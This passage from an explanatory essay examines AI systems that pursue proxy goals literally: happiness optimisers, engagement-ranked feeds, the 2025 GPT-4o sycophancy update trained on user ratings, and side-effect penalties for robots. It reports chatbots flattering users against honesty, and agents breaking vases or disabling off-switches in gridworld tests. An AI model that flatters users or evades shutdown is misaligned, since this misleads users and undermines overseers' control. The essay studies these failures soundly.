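Switching the goal to life satisfaction helps less than you might expect. People are satisfied when they judge that their life meets their standards, and as Hibbard conceded, a system can change those standards.

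The third premise leaves out time and budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug costs $200 a year and adds 3 points to a person's happiness on a ten-point scale, while a better home costs $10,000, adds 2 points and lasts 20 years. Each point of happiness costs $67 a year with the drug and $250 a year with the home, so a system on a tight budget buys the drug. If people develop a tolerance and the drug's effect falls to half a point, its cost per point rises to $400 a year and the system builds homes instead. With unlimited money it would provide both, as long as their effects add together. The system's choice depends entirely on the costs and the effects on happiness, because its goal gives no value to drugs or homes in themselves.

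That makes the second premise the important one, and it is partly a matter for experiment.

### Trials of cash, therapy and antidepressants

No trial has compared a happiness drug with social reform, but several have compared treating people's minds with improving their circumstances. *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* (Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro, 2020) reports one such trial from rural Kenya. Its 5,756 participants received cash, a five-week course of psychotherapy, both or neither. The cash was worth $1,076 after adjusting for local prices. According to the World Bank's *Maybe money can buy happiness*, that was $485 at the exchange rate, or about 20 months of one person's consumption.

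A year later, the people who got cash consumed more, owned more and had higher psychological well-being than those who got nothing. The psychotherapy had no measurable effect on well-being or economic outcomes, even among people who started with poor mental health. Cash and therapy together had about the same effects as cash alone.

The Kenyan researchers chose households because they were poor, not because anyone in them was depressed, and one short course of therapy can't represent all therapy. Therapy can clearly work, and at low cost, for people who have the illness it treats. *The Long-Run Effects of Psychotherapy on Depression, Beliefs, and Economic Outcomes*, by Bhat, De Quidt and colleagues, followed up 775 depressed adults in India who had taken part in two earlier trials. Four to five years after a brief course of psychotherapy, those who had received it were 11 percentage points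 less likely to be depressed than the comparison group. The better of the two programmes cost $66 a person.

Angelucci and Bennett (2024), in *The Economic Impact of Depression Treatment in India*, tested drug treatment for depression. They recruited 1,000 adults with symptoms of mild or moderate depression near Bangalore, 86 per cent of them women, and randomly assigned whole villages and urban wards to one of four groups. One group was offered eight months of free psychiatric care, usually with an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. Another was offered help with earning a living, through two three-hour group meetings followed by individual help with finding jobs, training or small loans. A third was offered both, and the fourth neither.

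The table shows each offer's effect on a standard depression score, compared with no offer. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and a negative number means less depression.

| Offer | During drug treatment | 16–26 months after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and livelihood help | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| Drugs alone | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Livelihood help alone | −0.08 | 0.01 |

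Only the effects in the first row are clearly distinguishable from zero. During treatment, the combined offer cut the share of people with moderate or severe depression by 15 percentage points. It cost $232 a person, compared with $221 for the drugs alone, and reduced depression 3.5 times as much over the whole study. These averages include everyone who received the offer, but only 45 per cent took up the psychiatric care, so the effect on people who took the drugs was probably larger.

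Nobody knows why the combination worked so well. The livelihood help didn't raise earnings, so it can't have worked by making people richer. Angelucci and Bennett suggest that the meetings may have given people informal support. Because the help changed so little about how people lived, the trial also provides little evidence about social reform.

*The Long-Term Impact of Antidepressant Pharmacotherapy in India* (Angelucci and Bennett, 2025) found that, after seven years, the drug treatment no longer benefited mental health or income, perhaps because many people in the comparison group had recovered by themselves. But the treatment had brought recovery forward by up to 27 months without making relapse more common, and recovering more than two years earlier is a large benefit to someone who is depressed.

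Treating depression is different from drugging unhappy people. The people in the Indian trial had symptoms of depression, saw a psychiatrist and could refuse the tablets, as many did. Someone who is miserable because the landlord won't mend a leaking roof may not be ill. Antidepressants are also a poor model for the drug in the argument because they don't produce bliss. Angelucci and Bennett found no evidence that any of their treatments improved subjective well-being, even where depression fell.

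The second premise therefore looks false for existing drugs. A system ordered to raise well-being, and limited to the options in these trials, would do best to hand out cash. But the premise could still become true, because nothing known about the brain rules out a cheap drug that keeps people cheerful for years, and an optimiser able to do pharmacology would have a strong reason to look for one.

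### Whether people want only happiness

If somebody finds such a drug and happiness is all that people want, giving them the drug is a success, and the order left out nothing they want. The best-known argument that people want more than happiness is a thought experiment in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences in advance and come out every two years to choose more. Nozick expected people to refuse, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not only to feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and a body in a tank isn't brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality that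 nobody has manufactured.

Most people refuse the offer when researchers put it to them, but the answers change a lot with the details. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. Dan Weijers (2014) asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, had enjoyed most of his good experiences in the machine, and now had to choose between them. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill.

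| Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter the machine, much as Nozick described it (Weijers) | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about your real life (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Stay in the machine, when you are really a rich artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Stay in the machine, when you are really in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| The machine for the stranger (Weijers) | Just over half |
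| Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences (Hindriks and Douven) | About half |
| Take a pill that improves how well you function (Hindriks and Douven) | About nine in ten |

Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what you already have, explains part of this pattern. People who think they live in reality mostly want to stay there, and about half of those who imagine already living in the machine want to stay in it. If contact with reality were all that mattered, De Brigard's students should have chosen to leave the machine, whatever was waiting outside. Weijers designed the stranger's case so that neither option was the familiar one, and opinion split nearly evenly.

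The pills matter most for the drug argument. Many people who would refuse to enter a tank would take a pill, so some of the resistance to Nozick's machine is probably an objection to tanks and electrodes. The option in the last row is the most popular, and it resembles a good medicine, which helps a person deal with the world without replacing it.

Surveys about imaginary machines are weak evidence because respondents have never faced a choice like that. In 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people about more familiar decisions. They described pairs of options, such as a job with more pay and less sleep and one with less pay and more sleep, and asked which option would make people happier and which they would choose.

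The two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time. In the other 17 per cent, people said they would choose an option they did not expect to make them happiest. Some of those answers must be slips, but if slips were equally common on both questions, they would produce mismatches in both directions about equally often. The actual mismatches leaned in particular directions. Expected effects on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped explain their choices, even after the researchers allowed for expected happiness. The choices were hypothetical, though most were of a kind people really face.

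People choosing between two ordinary jobs usually want the one they expect to enjoy more, so a weak system that recommended jobs on that basis would usually pick the one they'd choose. But we can't infer much from this about whether people would want permanent bliss in a tank, where they would be as happy as possible but have no purpose or control.

### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad in itself, can accept all of these findings. People may refuse the machine because it is unfamiliar, because they expect it to break down, or because they can't quite imagine being unable to tell its experiences from real ones. People can also want things that are not good for them. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that our attachment to reality comes from the pursuit of happiness, since people who keep in touch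 with the world have generally been happier than people who don't.

The reply works against anyone who treats the refusals as proof that hedonism is false, but it is weaker as a defence of the drug. When Weijers removed most of the bias, nearly half of the people he asked still chose reality for the stranger, so bias doesn't seem to explain all the refusals.

A separate objection concerns autonomy. People can refuse Nozick's machine, but an optimiser ordered to make people happy has no reason to ask for their consent unless asking affects how happy they become. Someone who would gladly take the drug can still object to having it put in the water supply. Asking people afterwards wouldn't reveal their considered preference, meaning what they would want after reflection and with the relevant facts, because a drug that makes people content with everything will also make them content with having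 been drugged.

The objection from truth is that feelings normally give people information. A tenant who feels miserable about a damp flat has a reason to complain or move out. If a drug removes the misery, the mould is still bad for the tenant's lungs. A hedonist can agree that this matters, because lung disease hurts, but must add that it would stop mattering if the drug also dulled that pain. Many people will find that hard to accept. They would also pity a man who is happy only because he wrongly believes that his children love him, even if he never finds out.

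Better living conditions have value apart from the feelings they cause. The Kenyan families who received cash had more food, more property and higher well-being, but an AI ordered only to produce a feeling would count just the well-being. A repaired building also shelters later tenants, who may not have taken any drug. A hedonist would count their comfort, and so would an optimiser whose order covered future people, but one scored only on this year's residents would not.

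The test for literal goal-pursuit is whether the person who gave the order would reject the result, so the dispute over hedonism matters less than it first appears. A minister who asked for a happier country would almost certainly reject one where people were sedated and still lived in the same damp flats. Even if the hedonists are right and the minister is mistaken to reject it, the system has not done what the minister wanted.

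## Feeds and chatbots trained on clicks and ratings

Billions of people use systems that companies tune to signs of approval. Social media companies rank posts largely by how likely a user is to click on them, like them or linger over them. Chatbot companies train their models partly on users' ratings. Researchers have measured how well these proxies track what users want.

"What users want" can mean their stated preference (what they say they want), their revealed preference (what their choices suggest), or their considered preference (what they would want on reflection). What is good for them may differ from all three. These four usually agree, as when a thirsty person asks for water and drinks it. In each invented example below, one differs from the other three.

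| The odd one out | Example |
|---|---|
| What a person says | A woman tells a survey that she wants more foreign news, because it sounds respectable. She never opens any, wouldn't want it on reflection and would get nothing from it. |
| What a person chooses | A man watches short videos until two in the morning. He says he wants to stop, would still say so after reflection, and needs the sleep. |
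| What a person would want after reflection | A woman says she wants a job abroad and takes it, and it suits her very well. If she knew how ill her brother was, she would stay near him at some cost to herself. |
| What is good for a person | A man says he wants to smoke and does. He would carry on even after studying all the evidence, and it is ruining his lungs. |

### Theories of preference

The economist Paul Samuelson founded the theory of revealed preference in a 1938 paper. He wanted to explain what people buy without guessing what they think. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the one she bought. If she is consistent, she won't then buy the other basket on a day when she could afford either. Anyone can check this from prices and receipts. Inferring preferences from behavior also appeals to companies that run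 feeds, because they can record every click but can't see whether users regret it.

Sen attacked the theory in "Rational Fools" (1977), partly with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and he takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small one. His friend asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, so the choice wouldn't have shown which apple he wanted. Sen called it commitment when people act on a principle in a way that lowers their own welfare. If people do that, we can't infer their welfare directly from their choices.

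John Harsanyi, another economist, separated manifest preferences from true ones in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977). Manifest preferences are those shown in people's behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were calm. Harsanyi thought that a person's true preferences determine what is good for them. On his view the table is wrong about the smoker, because if the man would still smoke after meeting those conditions, smoking is best for him overall, even if it damages his lungs. Harsanyi also refused to count malicious preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy, when working out what is good for society. This would matter for a feed, since some people enjoy seeing their opponents insulted.

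In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster raised a difficulty for theories that count only satisfied wants. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person has unconsciously stopped wanting what they can't get. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, then under these theories he loses nothing when they are kept from him. Elster distinguishes this from learning. An adaptive preference tends to change as soon as the options do, but someone who has lived in both a city and a village and prefers the village will probably still prefer it when a city flat becomes available.

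Adaptive preferences matter for a programme to end poverty. Suppose an official asks a woman who walks an hour a day for water what would help her most, and she asks for a better bucket. It may never have occurred to her that she could have a tap. A system that delivers the bucket gives her what she asked for and what she would choose from the options she knows about. People's reports about their own lives can adapt as well. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, even though widows were an especially deprived group.

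This doesn't mean the official should ignore the woman and install a tap. She may know that the last one broke within a month and nobody fixed it. The official could tell her that a tap is possible, explain who would maintain it, and ask again. Giving her money, as the Kenyan cash trials did, would also give her more options without anyone else deciding what she should want.

### A model of scrolling

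Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company can misread what its users want even if it cares only about their welfare and not about advertising revenue. They compare this to a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

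In their model, a user has a thoughtful self and an impulsive self, and looks at posts one at a time. The thoughtful self gets an average value v from each post until it loses interest. The chance that it stays interested after each post is q. Looking at a post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Finally, p is the chance that a post tempts the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness. On average,

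session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user sees while still interested, and the second covers the posts that follow. If the total value is negative, the thoughtful self doesn't open the feed.

In the invented figures below, v is 1.5 and W is 1, so the user gains 0.5 from each post while interested and loses 1 on each post after that.

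| Feed | Posts seen while interested | Posts seen afterwards | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer (p = 0) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish (p = 0.75) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Even more moreish (p = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish (p = 0.9) | The user stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

A company that records only session length can't tell the second row from the third. If it gradually makes the feed more moreish, sessions get longer, and the company will think it is doing well right up to the point where the user gets nothing from the feed. If it makes the feed any more moreish than that, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user zero value.

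Some tempting posts are also good, so removing all moreishness isn't always best. Suppose v rises from 1.5 by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p. The value to the user then peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and sessions average 11 posts. The longest sessions, at nearly 19 posts, are again worth nothing to the user.

The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a judgment about people that the mathematics doesn't establish. It also makes feeds look better than they are by assuming that the thoughtful self always knows whether a visit is worth it, so on average nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. Real people open apps out of habit. Still, the model suggests that whether people come back over several months is better evidence of value than how long they stay on a given evening.

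### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an actual feed diverged from what users wanted. The study was done in February 2023 on Twitter, now X, whose algorithm then ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and video views.

The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all these tweets in random order, without knowing which set each tweet came from. They answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

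The table compares the algorithm's choices with the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, and all of them are statistically significant.

| Participants' judgment | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 |
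| How readers felt about their political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so by revealed preference they preferred the algorithm. When asked, they also preferred its choices overall, but only slightly, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The gap between clicks and stated preferences was therefore mostly limited to political tweets, and engagement seems to have been a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted from the rest.

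Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets, out of about 20, that each person most wanted to see. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than the ones the algorithm picked. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the simulated feed dropped tweets from the other side, as many participants wanted to hear mainly from people who agreed with them. The simulated feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own group than the algorithm's feed, but about as much towards the reader's opponents.

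This may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might welcome polite posts from their opponents if the pool included any. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, much of the problem disappeared. Milli and colleagues also note that earlier work on Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own group.

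### Feeds ranked for other purposes

A company could rank posts by their effect on society instead of trying to measure users' preferences better. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five ways of doing this in the largest experiment of its kind. The experiment included 9,386 Americans and ran for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension changed some participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds and left the others' unchanged. Some versions of the feeds promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, one added news from reliable sources, and others favoured posts that both parties' supporters would value or that broke political stereotypes.

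Taken together, the new feeds slightly reduced hostility between the parties' supporters. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points. That would undo about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar drop of 2.1 points after moving hostile posts down people's X feeds for ten days. By contrast, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching X users between the standard algorithm and a chronological feed didn't change how they felt about the other party. The effect seems to depend more on what replaces the engagement ranking than on removing it.

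The effect on time spent was small and mixed. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X could apparently have made its feed less divisive and increased use, so its ranking was not the best one for engagement.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and the posts that broke stereotypes. Reducing hostility addresses something that an engagement objective leaves out, but it doesn't account for whether people enjoy the feed. The most promising design, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced hostility without measurably worsening users' experience. Northwestern University (2026) describes a similar result from a study of about 20 million posts over two months. A feed that limited the influence of very frequent and extreme posters cut exposure to toxic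 content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

These effects are small, and Stray and colleagues could change only what people saw on desktop computers. They expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have less reason to write angry posts. That is plausible, but experiments on individual users can't show it.

### The GPT-4o update

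Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether they liked an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used such feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. A model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past chats, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

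Giving user ratings more weight in training can push a model towards flattery. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, but raising their share to 40 per cent puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then favours flattery, though nobody has asked for it and the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

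OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. It praised them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

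Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is a measured case of literal goal-pursuit because the update earned approval in a way that OpenAI rejected. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports the results of removing only the ratings signal.

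### What flattery does to people's judgment

Later experiments suggest that the problem goes beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases on average.

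The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a flattering version and half one that didn't simply endorse what they had done. On seven-point scales, the people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Training a chatbot on those ratings would produce more of the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

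Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They also heard only one side of each real conflict, and some participants may have been right. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about conflicts and imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, but the situation was less realistic.

Flattery can also keep people from learning facts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was simply "even numbers", with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Of the people who instead saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent worked it out, nearly five times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's examples could all be correct and still mislead, because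 they kept fitting what the person already believed.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less damage. They gave one language model four sets of instructions and tested how often it stayed accurate when a user kept pushing a wrong answer. About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written.

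| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other versions |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Higher |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | About the same as with no special instructions |

A fourth version, which flattered more gently, also got about the same ratings as the model with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain cite an earlier international survey in which truthfulness was the most common answer when people were asked what they wanted from AI. Yet participants in this study were least satisfied with the version that stuck to the truth best.

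The flattering versions didn't affect how often people changed their opinions, and the finished emails were equally good with all four versions. Extreme flattery also did no better than the model's ordinary behaviour. This suggests that ratings reward flattery only up to a point, so a system trained on them won't necessarily keep getting worse. But that point may already be too high, since the ordinary version abandoned many correct answers under pressure.

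Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran one for three weeks with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. People with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They seem to have become less satisfied by comparing the people they knew with the chatbot, because they now felt almost as well understood by it.

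The drop is small, but preference-based training is bad at detecting this kind of change. The chatbot raised people's standard for feeling understood, and their friends then fell short of it. If people then seek more advice from the chatbot, a company will record that as a preference for its product, even though the product helped create that preference.

### Asking people, or deciding for them

One remedy is to rely less on clicks and more on what people say. Some platforms already ask users how interested they are in a post and use the answers in ranking. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed this can help keep users. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so a system has much less data to learn from.

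A deeper difficulty is that a thumbs-up is itself a stated preference. The GPT-4o update went wrong with stated approval, not with clicks. A person who says in a survey that they want truthful AI is thinking about AI in general, while a person who rates a chatbot after arguing with it is thinking about how the argument felt. These stated preferences conflict, so what a company asks, and when, matters a great deal.

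After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has visible results, such as when a user quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement and regrets it a month later. It may not help with subtler effects. In the three-week study, people kept finding the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better understood by it over time.

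A company could aim for considered preferences instead, and train a chatbot to give the answer a person would want if they were calm and knew the facts. Harsanyi's definition describes that target but gives no way to measure it. Somebody has to decide which facts matter and how much reflection is enough. The result could easily be paternalistic, and it would be hard to argue with because the company could dismiss a user's objection as only a manifest preference.

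Some users also have good reasons to want validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some people who said that ChatGPT's affirmation had improved their mental health, and others who thought it had isolated them. Someone who has just left a violent partner may need to hear that they did the right thing, and a chatbot that always presented the other side would serve them badly.

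Letting people choose avoids some of this. A user can set a time limit on a feed in the morning, when they are more reflective, and OpenAI has proposed letting people pick from several default personalities. But when Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. It's hard to call that choice a mistake based on three short conversations. The other 45.4 per cent would still be worse off if a company gave everyone the flattering one.

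### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People work out their preferences from deeper values, and do so differently in different situations. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, or adapt to what is available, and sometimes people choose to change them. Correcting people's factual mistakes doesn't solve this, because their values can change without either the old or the new ones being mistaken. An assistant that serves only a person's current preferences may influence their later ones, and the preferences alone don't show whether that influence was acceptable.

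Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train AI systems to meet the standards of a role. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It gives the person's values more weight than a passing request, doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to help them harm others. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards, and these would differ between systems. A person's preferences would still matter, but as information about how to do the job well. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people can easily trade price against quality, they accept that a simple score is often good enough.

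They add that developers already do more of this than they admit. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one the rater would enjoy. The ratings are then evidence of how well the answers meet a standard. This describes paid raters with written instructions well, but it fits ChatGPT's thumbs-up button much less, because users can press it for any reason.

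A defender of preferences can reply that standards have the same problem. If a standard is legitimate because the people it affects agreed to it, then it rests on their preferences about how assistants should behave, which can be as uninformed or adaptive as any others. People who have only known feeds full of outrage might agree to a standard that permits it, and a poor community might ask very little of a benefits system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that many social norms are oppressive, so they need a way to tell good standards from bad ones. It is hard to see how they could do that without considering what people would want on reflection.

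The reply is right about where standards get their authority, but the proposal still has a practical advantage. People can debate a standard in public before a system is in use, and can reject it openly, which they can't do with a preference a company has inferred from their clicks. A shared standard also gives a company grounds to hold back a product its users like.

GPT-4o shows how much that advantage depends on enforcement. OpenAI already had a written standard, its Model Spec, with a rule against sycophancy. It didn't prevent the update because no launch test measured sycophancy and the company trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts. OpenAI has since added such tests and says it will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when its metrics are good. The tests are proxies too, and a model trained to pass them could learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery they detect.

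## A household robot told to fetch a box

Unlike feeds and chatbots, which get some signal of what people like, a household robot might get none about most of the things in a room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot, like the one in the comparison with contracts, that is rewarded only for moving a box. If a vase of water is on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over.

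The designer could penalize the robot for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the list of conditions would keep growing, as it did with the wish for a rescue. Amodei and colleagues point out that very different tasks have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. A remedy that works for one task might therefore work for many. Researchers have since tried penalizing the robot for changing its surroundings, and having it treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

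### A penalty for changing the world

An impact penalty is a term subtracted from the reward for changing the world more than the task requires. The robot's score becomes

task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares with the actual state. The measure of change, d, is the distance between the two, and λ is the penalty for each unit of change.

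Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. Fetching the box takes 10 steps if the robot breaks the vase and 14 if it goes around, so it goes around only if the penalty for breaking the vase is more than 4 points. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, but does have to choose a baseline, a measure and a λ that together bring the penalty above 4.

A robot that is penalized for irreversible changes can still make them when the result is worth enough. A flat ban would be simpler, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a robot under such a ban could never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs.

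They compare three baselines, each of which has its own weakness.

| Baseline | What the designer compares the room with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room as it was when the robot began | The robot blocks changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The room as it would be now if the robot had never acted | The robot may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The room as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot has no reason to stop a delayed harm it has already set in motion |

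The measure of change matters just as much. An obvious choice is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But nobody can get back after breaking one vase or after breaking a hundred, so both would cost the same. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many possible states of the world the robot has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0).

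The sum runs over all N possible states s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can still reach state s and 0 if it can't.

If the robot can stand on 20 squares and the vase can be whole or broken, there are 40 states. The robot can reach all 40 before the vase breaks, but only the 20 with a broken vase afterwards, so d is 0.5. Moving the box adds nothing, since the robot could carry it back. With d at 0.5, the penalty is above 4 whenever λ is above 8.

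Under this measure, the penalty rises with each broken vase, though not by much. Each broken vase halves the number of states still in reach, so the first adds 0.5 to d, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. With λ at 10, the robot would go round the first vase but walk through the second if the first were already broken. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most. This would help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

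### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how well the robot could still pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the stated reward R with

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here, s is the current state, a is the action the robot is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the robot could go on to get on extra goal i if it took action a now. Both sums run over all the extra goals.

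Suppose there are three extra goals, and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase makes one of them impossible, perhaps putting flowers in the vase. The scores change by 10 in total, and dividing by the original total of 30 gives one third, so λ has to be above 12 to make the robot go round the vase.

The designer can generate the extra goals at random, as Turner and colleagues did, and five were enough in their tests. This works because damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, would hinder almost anything else a robot might do on a factory floor.

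The vertical bars in the formula mean that the robot is penalized for becoming more able as well as less able. Turner and colleagues included the bars because a robot that disables its off-switch can go on pursuing all its goals, so a penalty that counted only losses would be zero.

### The early tests

Researchers first tested these penalties between 2018 and 2020, mostly on small programs that learned from scratch in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In one test, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the robot's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it aside but leaves the robot able to move it back.

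Turner and colleagues used a version of this test and four others.

| What the robot should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
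| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

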